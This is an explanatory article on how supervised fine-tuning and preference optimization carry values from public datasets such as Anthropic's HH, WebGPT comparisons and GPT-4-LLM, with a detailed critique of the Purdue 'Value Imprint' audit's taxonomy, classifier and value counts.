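# Which Values Public Fine-Tuning Data Teaches Language Models: Information-Seeking, Prosocial and Rights-Based Values

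## How fine-tuning data can carry a value

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. A pretrained model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions or carry out requests. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully assembled set of examples. Several of the datasets that researchers use for fine-tuning are public.

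Fine-tuning data consist of requests and answers, and both can reflect human values. A dataset may contain thousands of questions about history and cooking but hardly any about asylum law. Its answers may flatter users or contradict them. When people chose between two answers, they may have favoured the blunter one. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues at Purdue University (2024) labelled three public datasets by human value. They found that requests for information and knowledge dominated, while justice, human rights and animal rights were among the rarest categories.

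The effect of a value's frequency in fine-tuning data depends on the training method. A value that appears in 3% of the examples influences a model that imitates every example quite differently from a model that learns only from the difference between two answers.

### Example answers and preference pairs

Imitation is the simpler method. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model receives an instruction and one example answer, and training adjusts its parameters to make that answer more probable. These pairs of an instruction and a single answer are called instruction data. For the InstructGPT models, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), hired labelers wrote the example answers for about 13,000 prompts.

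Writing good answers takes time, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better. A preference pair records this judgment as a prompt, the answer someone preferred (the chosen answer), and the other answer (the rejected answer). Training on such pairs is called preference optimization.

The older way to do this uses a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers train it on the pairs so that chosen answers tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. The language model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty if the language model changes too much from its starting version. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

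Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), skipping the reward model makes the method much simpler to implement and training more stable.

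Two of the datasets in the Purdue audit hold preference pairs, and one does not.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's HH dataset ("helpful and harmless", published as hh-rlhf). Crowdworkers talked to language models and chose between two answers at every turn. Workers who asked for ordinary help picked the more helpful answer, while those who wrote red-teaming prompts (meant to provoke a harmful answer) picked the more harmful one, which counts as the worse answer.

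In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) released the WebGPT comparisons, a set of 19,578 items from an OpenAI project on models that search the web before answering a question. Each item contains a question, two answers with their supporting quotations, and a score for each answer. The two scores sum to zero, and a positive score marks the preferred answer.

*Instruction Tuning with GPT-4* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced GPT-4-LLM, for which GPT-4 wrote one answer to each of the 52,002 instructions in Alpaca, an earlier Stanford dataset. These 52,002 items are instruction data rather than preference pairs. Each has only one answer, so it cannot record a choice between answers.

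### Questions, answers, choices

A preference dataset comes about in steps, and Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write those steps as a product of three probabilities. With $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the two answers and $c$ for the label that marks the preferred one, it reads:

$$\Pr(x, y_1, y_2, c) = \Pr(x)\cdot \Pr(y_1, y_2 \mid x)\cdot \Pr(c \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

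First, someone, often an annotator, writes a prompt. One or more language models then produce candidate answers, and a judge, usually a person, picks one.

A value can drop out at any of these steps. Take concern for farm animals, and the question of which eggs to buy.

- Nobody asks about it. If the prompts contain nothing on eggs, meat or farming, the occasion to weigh the hens' welfare never comes up.
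- The two answers do not differ on it. Someone does ask about eggs, but both answers compare only price and taste, or both mention cages in much the same way. The annotator then has nothing to choose between on this point, however strongly they feel about it.
- It loses the choice. One answer brings up the cages, the other does not, and annotators prefer the other.

If the welfare answer loses nearly every comparison, the data teach the model to leave the hens out. This is much worse than if the welfare answer wins about half the time, which gives the model no overall direction.

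Movva and colleagues distinguish between measurable and expressed preferences. A measurable preference is a feature on which the answers in a dataset's pairs differ, and an expressed preference is a feature that predicts which answer won. Their example is whether an answer emphasizes secular or traditional values. If the two answers in every pair emphasize the same kind of values, the dataset cannot be used to measure a preference between the two kinds. Hiring more annotators will not help, because the problem has to be fixed when the answers are written.

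How the candidate answers are generated matters even when annotators receive the same instruction. Movva and colleagues compare PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets whose annotators were told to begin conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 different models, and its pairs differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the topic at all. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model prompted to give four answers with "diverse values", and they differ more in content, such as whether they raise environmental issues or social justice.

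An expressed preference is a correlation. Annotators may have picked the answer that mentioned cages because it was clearer, not because it mentioned cages. Their reason matters less for training, because a model can learn a feature that is more common in preferred answers whether or not it was why annotators preferred them.

### What both answers share cancels out

Reward models usually rest on a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. Write $r(x, y)$ for the reward (the score) of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one. Then

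$$p(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in score into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 2 gives 0.88, and a deficit of 2 gives 0.12. Fitting the reward model means finding scores under which the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible, that is, making the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs as small as possible. (Nakano and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each side.)

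The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so anything that adds the same amount to both has no effect. Suppose a prompt asks which eggs to buy, and each answer's score is a sum of parts, with invented numbers. An answer gets 2 points for being about eggs. Answer A gets another 1.2 for its clear advice, while answer B is vaguer and gets 0.4. Mentioning how the hens live adds 1.5.

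| Case | Score of A | Score of B | Difference | Probability that A wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither answer mentions the hens | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Same, but the topic is worth −5 and not 2 | −3.8 | −4.6 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Both mention the hens | 4.7 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Only A mentions the hens | 4.7 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 0.91 |
| Only B mentions the hens | 3.2 | 3.9 | −0.7 | 0.33 |

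The prediction stays at 0.69 whether the topic is worth 2 points or −5. Mentioning the hens affects the prediction only when just one of the two answers does it. Training works in the opposite direction, inferring the scores from the choices. A thousand pairs in which both answers mention the hens would fit equally well whether the mention is worth 1.5 points, nothing, or −4, so the reward model cannot learn the mention's value from them.

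Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, $r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)$. They prove that equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal model under reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Adding a reward for the prompt's topic alone therefore changes neither. People who build reward models encounter this in practice. OpenAI's InstructGPT team noted that their loss "is invariant to shifts in reward" and had to fix the zero point by hand. When Bai and colleagues tested their reward models for gender bias, they compared differences between scores because a single score is "not directly meaningful".

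DPO depends on this cancellation. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the same for the model before preference optimization. Rafailov and colleagues show that the reward for which a given model $\pi$ would be optimal is

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

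where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which is very expensive even to estimate. But it depends on the prompt alone. Put this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and $Z(x)$ drops out. What remains is a score that comes straight from the language model's own probabilities, $s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, so the loss over $N$ pairs needs no reward model:

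$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x_i, y_{w,i}) - s_\theta(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

Each training step adjusts the model to make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The adjustment is larger when the model currently ranks the rejected answer above the chosen one. If the two answers were identical, the two effects would cancel and the pair would not change the model.

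The theorem, however, covers only what depends on the prompt alone. A property that both answers happen to share, like the mention of the hens, cancels exactly only if the score is a sum of its parts, as it is in the table. A real reward model is a neural network, and its score may not be such a sum. Mentioning the hens might raise the score of a clear answer more than that of a muddled one, and then the shared property would not fully cancel.

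The number of pairs on a topic still matters despite cancellation. If only 30 pairs out of 10,000 concern farming, the reward model has few examples of what people prefer in answers about farming, and it may extrapolate badly from other topics such as cooking and car repair. But a low count by itself is evidence only that the reward model has little information about a topic, not that it has learned to score the topic lower. The choice of topics also matters during reinforcement learning, when the language model is trained on prompts the developers supply. For InstructGPT, these were a separate set of about 31,000 prompts without human labels.

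### Imitation counts every example

Supervised fine-tuning contains no subtraction. For a dataset of $N$ examples its loss is an average, which Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, set beside the formulas for preference optimization:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Each fine-tuning example adds a term to the training loss that makes the model more likely to give that example's answer. Suppose 300 of 10,000 answers mention animal welfare, so they supply 3% of the terms. Adding 300 more such answers raises the share to 600 of 10,300, or nearly 6%. If the additions were instead 300 preference pairs in which both answers mention animal welfare, they would teach the model almost nothing about whether to mention it.

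In instruction data, the frequency of a kind of answer directly affects how strongly the model learns it, but not in strict proportion. An example changes the model less as its answer becomes more probable, so the thousandth recipe has less effect than the tenth. A long answer contributes more than a short one because its log-probability is a sum over all its words. Instruction tuning trains the model to imitate every answer, including callous ones, whereas preference training can use a callous answer as the rejected half of a pair.

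Obi and colleagues call all three of their sources RLHF datasets, but GPT-4-LLM is instruction data. Peng and colleagues also produced comparison data, in which GPT-4 rated answers from three models, but that is a separate set, and the audit used the instructions, each with a single answer. A tally of values in these 52,002 items therefore comes fairly close to describing what a model trained on them would imitate.

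Preference pairs can also serve as instruction data. When no fine-tuned starting model is available, Rafailov and colleagues first train the model to reproduce the chosen answers and only then apply DPO. In that first step, how often a value appears among the chosen answers matters.

### Three senses of "a value in the data"

The phrase can refer to what someone asks about, to what an answer is like, or to which answer wins.

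The subject of a request determines very little about the values in the reply. Bhatia and colleagues contrast "What is the current immigration rate?" with "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Both are about immigration, but only the second asks for a judgment about what ought to happen. A count of topics would group them together, just as it would group a request for help with an asylum application with a request for a joke about refugees.

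An answer can also express a value. A reply to the question about closing the gates may support immigration, oppose it or stay neutral. Bhatia and colleagues measure a model's value on a topic by the probabilities of these three stances, averaged over many questions. An answer can express a value that wasn't in the request, as when a reply about eggs brings up the hens' cages. It can also leave out a value that the request raises, as when a question about torture gets only a list of dates.

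Data can carry a value through the direction of a choice only if it pairs chosen answers with rejected ones. It carries a value this way when answers that display the value tend to be chosen or tend to be rejected. The value gap is the difference in values or stance between chosen and rejected answers, and preference optimization needs this gap to move a model's values in a definite direction. A dataset can contain many questions about human rights, all with respectful answers, and still have no value gap on the subject.

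The Purdue counts cannot show whether the preference data favors a value or disfavors it. For the HH dataset, Obi and colleagues labelled both the chosen and the rejected answers, turning roughly 169,000 pairs into 338,704 items. A value that appeared only in chosen answers would therefore have received the same count as one that appeared equally often but only in rejected answers. For the WebGPT comparisons, they joined each question to the first of its two answers, regardless of which answer people had preferred. Each label covered both the question and the answer, so the counts mix what people asked about with what the answers were like.

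## The audit that counted values in three datasets

Obi and colleagues built their list of values to count from academic philosophy. On 31 October 2023, they searched nine journals, including *Ethics*, *Noûs*, *Utilitas* and *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, for the phrase "human value" and collected 2,361 items. After removing 35 duplicates, they excluded 158 articles they could not access, 425 items that were not research articles, and 1,623 that had no meaningful bearing on the values in AI systems, which left 120 articles.

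The researchers labeled each article with the one value it mainly discussed, then built categories by grouping similar values. Fairness, rights and equity, for example, went under justice. In two more passes, they checked that each narrow value belonged in its category and that the values in each category fit a common ethical tradition. They ended up with seven categories.

The philosophical support for these categories is uneven. The published taxonomy cites 33 works for justice and rights, the most for any category, and seven for Information Seeking, the fewest. To judge by their titles, four of those seven are about utilitarian or consequentialist ethics. The narrower values under Information Seeking are efficiency, desire fulfilment and interest achievement. The category's description says it was the most common in the preference data, so the team must have written at least that description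 after looking at the data. This is a defensible way to make a coding scheme for conversations with an assistant, but "Information Seeking" comes closer to describing what people do with an assistant than to naming a value that philosophers argue about.

### Seven categories, one label per item

| Category | What it covers | Example from the HH dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information Seeking | Information for immediate, practical use | A user asks for the nearest place to get a flu vaccination, and the assistant names a clinic |
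| Wisdom/Knowledge | Knowledge for deeper understanding, as well as skill and creativity | A user asks which branch of the military has the most personnel |
| Duty/Accountability | Obligations to society and at work, such as obeying the law and keeping confidences | A user wants to rob their dentist, and the assistant calls it a bad idea and a crime |
| Civility/Tolerance | Character and attitude towards others, such as courtesy and restraint | A user compares Latinos to rats, and the assistant declines to join in |
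| Empathy/Helpfulness | Understanding someone's situation and helping them through it | A user with anxiety wants to feel more comfortable around people |
| Well-being/Peace | Physical, mental and emotional thriving, as well as security | A user asks for the fastest way to lose ten pounds |
| Justice/Human & Animal Rights | Respect for the rights of people and animals, including equality and autonomy | A user asks how to buy a slave, and the assistant asks whether they are sure |

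The first two categories are hard to tell apart. According to Obi and colleagues, Information Seeking requests are more specific and urgent than Wisdom/Knowledge requests, need more accuracy, and come from users who treat the assistant as a machine for retrieving facts. The question about the military is specific and calls for an accurate answer, but it doesn't show how urgently the user needed one. The annotators filed it under Wisdom/Knowledge, though Information Seeking would have been just as reasonable.

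Other boundaries are just as unclear. A question about losing ten pounds counts as Well-being, while one about finding a flu vaccine counts as Information Seeking, though both are practical health questions. The example of the user with anxiety falls under Empathy, although Well-being explicitly covers mental health. Privacy is part of Duty in the taxonomy table but part of Justice in the discussion of the results.

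The annotator gives each item exactly one label, for the value they think is dominant. Suppose a tenant who uses a wheelchair asks how to word a letter to a landlord who refuses to put in a ramp. The request is practical and urgent, but it also concerns the rights of disabled people. If the annotator labels it Information Seeking, it doesn't count toward justice and rights. The share for justice and rights therefore includes only items in which the annotator thought rights were dominant. The share of items that touch on rights at all is presumably larger, but the audit doesn't show by how much.

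Annotators also have no label for items in which no value is at stake. If someone asks the assistant to correct a comma, an annotator still has to choose from the seven categories, and will most likely choose one of the two about information. This partly explains why information-utility values dominate.

The examples also show that the label tends to follow the value at stake in the request, however the assistant replies. The assistant's reply to the would-be slave owner, "Are you sure you want to do that?", hardly defends anyone's rights, but the item counts as Justice. In another conversation, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the assistant proposes changing the definition of a woman and calling women "Wombo". This uncivil answer came from the column of chosen answers, and the annotators labelled the conversation Civility/Tolerance. Obi and colleagues rightly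 present it as an example of harmful training data that an audit can reveal. They mention "several instances" of this kind but give no total.

### 6,501 labels by hand

Five researchers at Purdue labelled 6,501 items that they had drawn at random from the HH dataset. Four had graduate-level education, with backgrounds in ethics, computing and design, and the fifth was an undergraduate in web programming. Their nationalities included Indian, American, Nigerian and Pakistani. After several rounds of discussion and practice, all five independently labelled the same 200 items, and the team calculated their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

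$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the annotators' observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if they had assigned the same labels at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The team's alpha was 0.85. If the 200 items had the same mix of categories as the full sample, two annotators labelling at random would disagree on about 75% of items, so an alpha of 0.85 corresponds to disagreement on about 11%.

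This is a good result for a task that depends so much on judgment. It shows that five people who had trained together could apply the scheme consistently, but not that outsiders would apply it the same way. It is also a weak measure of agreement on rare categories. At the rate in the full sample, about six of the 200 items would have been about justice and rights, and disagreement on half of those would have had little effect on the overall score.

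In the main round, each researcher labelled a share of the items, and the team met regularly to cross-check labels and settle doubtful cases. Information seeking was the most common value, with 2,403 items, and justice and rights were the least common, with 203.

| Category | Items labelled by hand | Share | Items in the classifier's test set (approx.) | Classifier's F1 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
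| Information Seeking | 2,403 | 36.96% | 481 | 0.831 |
| Wisdom/Knowledge | 1,999 | 30.75% | 400 | 0.815 |
| Duty/Accountability | 619 | 9.52% | 124 | 0.813 |
| Civility/Tolerance | 495 | 7.61% | 99 | 0.808 |
| Empathy/Helpfulness | 396 | 6.09% | 79 | 0.629 |
| Well-being/Peace | 386 | 5.94% | 77 | 0.648 |
| Justice/Human & Animal Rights | 203 | 3.12% | 41 | 0.883 |

The two information-utility categories account for 67.7% of the hand-labelled HH items. The prosocial and civic categories (well-being, civility, empathy and justice) together account for 22.8%, and duty makes up the rest.

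### A classifier for the other 400,000

The three datasets together contain 410,284 items, too many to label them all by hand. Obi and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on 80% of the hand-labelled items and tested it on the remaining 20%, about 1,300 items. They used RoBERTa, a fairly small language model that researchers often adapt to classify text.

Rare categories are a problem for such training, because a classifier that never predicted "justice and rights" would still be right 97% of the time on that question. The team countered this with a weighted loss,

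$$\frac{1}{|D_{\text{train}}|}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)} w_{y_i}\, L\big(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

in which $L$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction on item $x_i$ and $w_{y_i}$ is a weight for the item's true category. If the weights are inversely proportional to the category's frequency, which is the usual choice, a mistake on a rights item costs about twelve times as much as a mistake on an Information Seeking item. The team also used weighted random sampling to assemble the training batches.

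The last column of the table gives the results, which come from Obi and colleagues' conference slides. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high. Precision is the share of items the classifier assigned to a category that really belong to it, and recall is the share of items belonging to the category that the classifier found. Overall accuracy on the test items was 80%. When people then checked 500 of the classifier's outputs, they agreed with 84% of the labels.

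Obi and colleagues attribute the weak scores for Empathy and Well-being to a shortage of examples and expect more data to help. But justice and rights scored highest with about half as many examples as either. More likely, Empathy and Well-being scored poorly because they overlap, as the case of the anxious user suggests, while requests about slavery or beating a dog contain words that make their category easy to identify.

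All the training and test items came from the HH dataset, so the F1 scores measure only how well the classifier does on HH conversations. It might do better or worse on WebGPT's questions or Alpaca's instructions. The human check could have shown whether it does, but Obi and colleagues report a single figure for all 500 outputs and don't break it down by dataset or category.

The classifier also received at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each item, which is a little under 100 English words. That is enough for a short question and the beginning of an answer. HH conversations often run to several turns, and *Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) used a model that accepts 4,096 tokens to fit them in.

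### What the counts come to

For each dataset, Obi and colleagues report the share of items the classifier put in each category. The table groups duty, civility, empathy and well-being together, and its first column repeats the hand labels for comparison.

| | HH, by hand | HH, chosen | HH, rejected | WebGPT | GPT-4-LLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of items | 6,501 | 169,352 | 169,352 | 19,578 | 52,002 |
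| Wisdom/Knowledge | 30.75% | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information Seeking | 36.96% | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| *Information-utility total* | *67.71%* | *65.55%* | *65.53%* | *83.84%* | *93.01%* |
| Duty, civility, empathy and well-being | 29.16% | 32.69% | 32.71% | 16.12% | 6.82% |
| Justice and rights | 3.12% | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |
| Items on justice and rights (approx.) | 203 | 2,981 | 2,981 | 8 | 88 |

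The most secure finding here is that information-utility values dominate. Their share of the HH dataset is 67.7% by the hand labels and 65.5% by the classifier. Many of the classifier's mistakes probably confuse Information Seeking with Wisdom/Knowledge, which doesn't change the combined total for the two.

The order of Information Seeking and Wisdom/Knowledge is much less certain. Information Seeking leads by six percentage points in the hand-labeled HH sample, but Wisdom/Knowledge leads by two in the classifier's labels. A random sample of 6,501 items should come within about 1.2 points of the true share of a category this size, so chance does not explain why Information Seeking fell from 37.0% by hand to 31.7% by classifier. The classifier seems to separate the two categories differently from the people who trained it. For the same reason, the contrast between WebGPT, with 5.7% Information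 Seeking, and GPT-4-LLM, with 26.5%, deserves little weight.

Information Seeking ranked third in WebGPT, so one of the four grouped categories must have ranked second, with more than 5.67% and at most 16.12%. If that category was duty, the ranking fits the claim that prosocial values come last. If it was one of the other three, a prosocial value outranked one of the two information-utility values in this dataset.

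The figures for justice and rights in HH are also inconsistent. The share was 3.12% in the annotators' labels and 1.76% in the classifier's. If the true share were 1.76%, a random sample of 6,501 would contain about 114 such items, give or take about 20, but the annotators found 203.

Could ordinary classifier error account for the gap? The number of items that a classifier assigns to a category is the true number times recall divided by precision. For a given F1 score, this ratio is smallest when precision is perfect, and then it equals

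$$\frac{F_1}{2 - F_1} = \frac{0.883}{1.117} \approx 0.79$$

With an F1 score of 0.883, the classifier should have assigned at least 0.79 × 3.12%, or about 2.5%, of HH items to justice and rights. It assigned only 1.76%, which implies an F1 score of at most about 0.72 on the whole dataset. So it probably did worse there than on the 1,300 test items, of which only about 41 were about rights. HH conversations often share their opening turns, so the training items may have included near-copies of test items, which would make the test score too high, but this is a guess. The shortfall is more surprising because the weighting in favour of rare categories would normally lead a classifier to predict them too often.

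The hand count puts justice and rights last in HH, and the machine count puts them last in all three datasets, so the ranking holds. But the 1.76% figure looks more precise than it is, and a human reader may well find a share closer to 3%.

### Chosen and rejected answers look alike

The most informative comparison in the audit is between the chosen and rejected items in HH. Wisdom/Knowledge makes up 33.84% of the chosen items and 33.71% of the rejected ones, a difference of about 220 items out of 169,352. Information Seeking is 0.11 percentage points more common in the rejected items. Justice and rights make up 1.76% of both.

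The audit can't show whether the people who compared the answers had any preference among values, because its method would produce nearly the same result whatever they preferred.

Each HH item is a whole conversation, and its chosen and rejected versions differ only in the last reply. If the label depends mostly on what the user asked, both versions will usually get the same label. Suppose the chosen answer to the would-be slave owner explains that slavery is a crime against a person, and the rejected answer offers tips. Both versions would count as Justice because they are about slavery, so the totals would not show even a strong preference for respecting human rights.

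The 128-token limit makes this worse. Software for this kind of classifier normally keeps the beginning of a long text and cuts off the end. If the shared part of a conversation is longer than 128 tokens, this would remove both the chosen and the rejected reply, so the classifier would get the same input twice and return the same label. The reply could affect the label only in shorter conversations.

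Even where the labels differ within a pair, column totals show only the net effect. Suppose 500 pairs carry the Justice label on the chosen side only, and another 500 on the rejected side only. The totals would match, just as they would if the label never differed within a pair. Someone would have to compare the labels pair by pair to count how often they change and in which direction. Obi and colleagues released the labels for both columns, so anyone who can match up the rows could do this, although the label would still not distinguish an answer that upholds a right from one that violates it.

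The audit read only one answer per question in the other two datasets, so it gives no information about direction there. It therefore mainly measures the subject matter of the data and hardly measures reward. Its shares are a poor guide to what a reward model would learn from HH and a better guide to what a model would imitate from GPT-4-LLM. *SEAL*, by Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, proposes a method that starts with a trained reward model and measures how much it rewards particular features.

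### Eight conversations about rights

The smallest figure in the audit is the 0.04% for justice and rights in WebGPT. Out of 19,578 items, that is about eight.

With numbers this small, a tiny error rate can swamp the real cases. If $T$ items out of $N$ truly belong to a category, $R$ is the classifier's recall and $f$ is its false-positive rate (the share of other items that it puts in the category by mistake), then the expected number of labels is

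$$R\,T + f\,(N - T)$$

A false-positive rate of 0.1% would add about 20 false labels in WebGPT, well over twice the number reported. Since the classifier assigned only about eight, its actual false-positive rate on this dataset must have been 0.04% or lower. That still leaves a lot of room:

| Items truly about rights | Recall | False-positive rate | Expected labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0.04% | 8 |
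| 5 | 80% | 0.02% | 8 |
| 10 | 80% | 0% | 8 |
| 16 | 50% | 0% | 8 |

The test on HH items can't distinguish these cases. About 1,260 of the test items were not about rights, and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce one or two false labels among them. A rate of 0.02% would most likely produce none, but a rate of 0.1% could easily produce none too. The human check of 500 outputs doesn't help either. If the team drew those at random from all 410,284, there is only about a 1% chance that they included any of the eight.

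A reader could quickly check whether the eight items are about rights. Finding the rights-based items that the classifier missed would take longer, because it would mean reading a large sample of the other 19,570.

The broad finding still holds. For rights to be the main subject of 1% of WebGPT items, the classifier would have had to miss about 190 of the 196 items about rights. Nothing in its results on HH suggests a failure on that scale. But the small shares are too uncertain to compare with one another. As measured, rights are about four times as common in GPT-4-LLM (0.17%) as in WebGPT (0.04%), and 44 times as common in HH as in WebGPT. The true ratios could be quite different. Using the hand labels would by itself raise the 44 to 78.

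Rare categories are a problem in other work on values too. Parappan and Henao sorted a collection of moral judgments by psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values. The value of stimulation accounted for less than 0.1% of the judgments. All of these had the same answer, so the researchers could not test how reliable their model was for that value.

### Would another list of values give another answer?

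Obi and colleagues compare their taxonomy with Schwartz's, which psychologists use to study what motivates people across cultures. They argue that Schwartz's values, such as self-direction, stimulation and hedonism, are too broad for auditing an AI system, while their own categories, such as Information Seeking and Duty, correspond directly to things an assistant does. They also consider Civility and Duty useful for moderating content and preventing harm, which they say Schwartz's theory does not address.

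The first point is fair, because it's hard to say what hedonism would mean as a label for a question about flu vaccines. The second goes too far, since Schwartz counts tolerance and social justice under the value he calls universalism, and politeness under conformity.

The comparison also shows how much the main result depends on the list of values. Schwartz's list has no value for seeking practical information, such as where the nearest clinic is. Under his scheme, some of the Wisdom/Knowledge items might count as self-direction, which includes curiosity, but many of the practical questions would have no obvious place. An audit of the same conversations using his list might well find that most of those in HH express no particular value, which would be less alarming than finding that information-utility values dominate. Obi and colleagues point out that a different taxonomy could lead to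 a different interpretation.

A different labelling rule would also change the figures. Parappan and Henao had GPT-4o-mini sort their moral judgments by Schwartz's values, and allowed each judgment to fall under several. Psychologists who checked a sample from each value agreed with 95% of the results. If an example could have several labels, the letter to the landlord could count under both information and rights.

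Obi and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy, which draws on English-language journals, is Western. They also describe the content of the three datasets as Western-oriented and warn that the classifier may do badly on non-Western preferences. The effect on the counts is hard to predict. A reader from another tradition might see obligations to parents or to a religious community in conversations that Obi and colleagues filed under Empathy or Information Seeking, and the taxonomy has no category specifically for either obligation.

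They also say that the taxonomy does not work for specialised data such as code and mathematics, and that a classifier learns only a rudimentary version of a value from its training examples. They ask users, in the documentation for the labels, to treat the predictions as pointers for improving datasets and not as absolutes.

### The case for concern

Obi and colleagues presented the audit at the NeurIPS 2024 machine learning conference, and they find its results worrying. They concede that an uneven distribution does not by itself make a model perform badly. Their main argument is that questions of justice take many forms, and a dataset with only a handful of such questions can cover only a few of those forms. A model trained on it would have little to go on in an unfamiliar case. They consider this most serious in fields such as medicine and law enforcement, and they suggest that a model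 should reach certain thresholds for the relevant values before anyone deploys it there. A medical model, for instance, should be able to reason about medical ethics as well as supply medical facts.

This argument does not depend on the counts measuring reward, and it is strong for two of the datasets, since eight or even 88 items can't cover much of what people might ask about rights. It is weaker for HH, where nearly 3,000 pairs are mainly about justice and rights even by the classifier's low figure. Obi and colleagues call it "virtually impossible" to capture the full range of such preferences in the three datasets. Whether 3,000 pairs are enough depends on how much they differ. If they were all variations on buying a slave, for example, they would teach a model little about asylum or disability. The audit did not measure how much the pairs differ.

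They also describe the values in a dataset as an affordance, a design term for what an object invites or allows its users to do. On this view, training a model on a dataset with little empathy limits how well it can handle conversations that call for empathy. The team did not train a language model or a reward model to test this prediction, but they propose training reward models with the value labels as future work.

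Ike Obi, the lead author, made the case to a general audience in The Next Web's *Research shows AI datasets have human values blind spots* (2025). He writes that the datasets had several examples of helpful answers to questions like "How do I book a flight?" but "very limited examples" on empathy, justice and human rights. This overstates the shortage of empathy examples in HH. The annotators put 6.09% of their sample in that category, which would be about 10,000 pairs in the whole dataset. Obi adds that the companies may no longer use these versions of their datasets. HH was still widely used outside Anthropic when the team did its work, with at least 109,200 downloads and more than 156 models trained or fine-tuned on it.

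Other researchers have since used the audit's labels, and some describe them inaccurately. People assigned or checked about 7,000 of the more than 410,000 labels, and each label applies to the request and the answer together. *Alignment Quality Index (AQI)* (2025), which proposes a measure of how well safe and unsafe answers separate inside a model, calls them "human-validated annotations of completions". Its index is lower for justice and rights (0.59) than for Information Seeking (0.84), but any errors in the machine labels affect that comparison.

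Parappan and Henao use the HH labels as a stand-in for the values behind people's choices. Their model uses the value category to help predict which of two answers people preferred. It was right on 64% of the pairs, compared with 61% for a baseline that ignored the categories. This gain is consistent with people judging answers to factual questions a little differently from answers to requests for comfort. But the label describes the conversation, and the person who made the choice may have had a different value in mind. For example, someone who preferred the more courteous of two answers about the military was acting on civility, but the pair would still count as Wisdom/Knowledge.

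Calling a value "underrepresented" implies that some share would be right, but the audit does not propose one. Equal shares would put each of the seven categories at 14.3%, so one conversation in seven would be mainly about justice and rights, and few people use an assistant that way. A dataset that matched everyday use would probably also consist largely of practical and factual questions. WebGPT's whole purpose was to answer questions, so a share of 84% for information and knowledge is about what one would expect.

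## Where the questions in the datasets come from

Each team determined its dataset's topics before any model wrote an answer. Paid crowdworkers made up the questions for the HH dataset, nearly all the questions in the WebGPT comparisons come from a Reddit forum, and a language model generated the instructions in GPT-4-LLM. These origins explain much of the imbalance that Obi and colleagues found. Whether the imbalance is a fault depends on what one compares it with.

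### Crowdworkers thinking of something to ask

Bai and colleagues chose conversation as the format for HH because almost any text-based task can be done as a conversation. They gave their crowdworkers broad instructions. In the helpful part, workers asked a language model for help or advice, or gave it a task such as editing a document. In the red-teaming part, the on-screen instructions were headed "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things", and workers tried to get the model to use abusive language or help with a harmful goal, such as planning a bank robbery.

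The team collected the data in three stages, with better models at each stage.

| Stage | What produced the answers | Helpful comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons | Red-teaming share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | A language model that behaves as if it had just read some example dialogues | 44,000 | 42,000 | 49% |
| Rejection sampling | The same model, with a reward model picking the best of (usually) 16 answers | 52,000 | 2,000 | 4% |
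| Online | Models trained with RLHF and updated about once a week | 22,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | | 118,000 | 44,000 | 27% |

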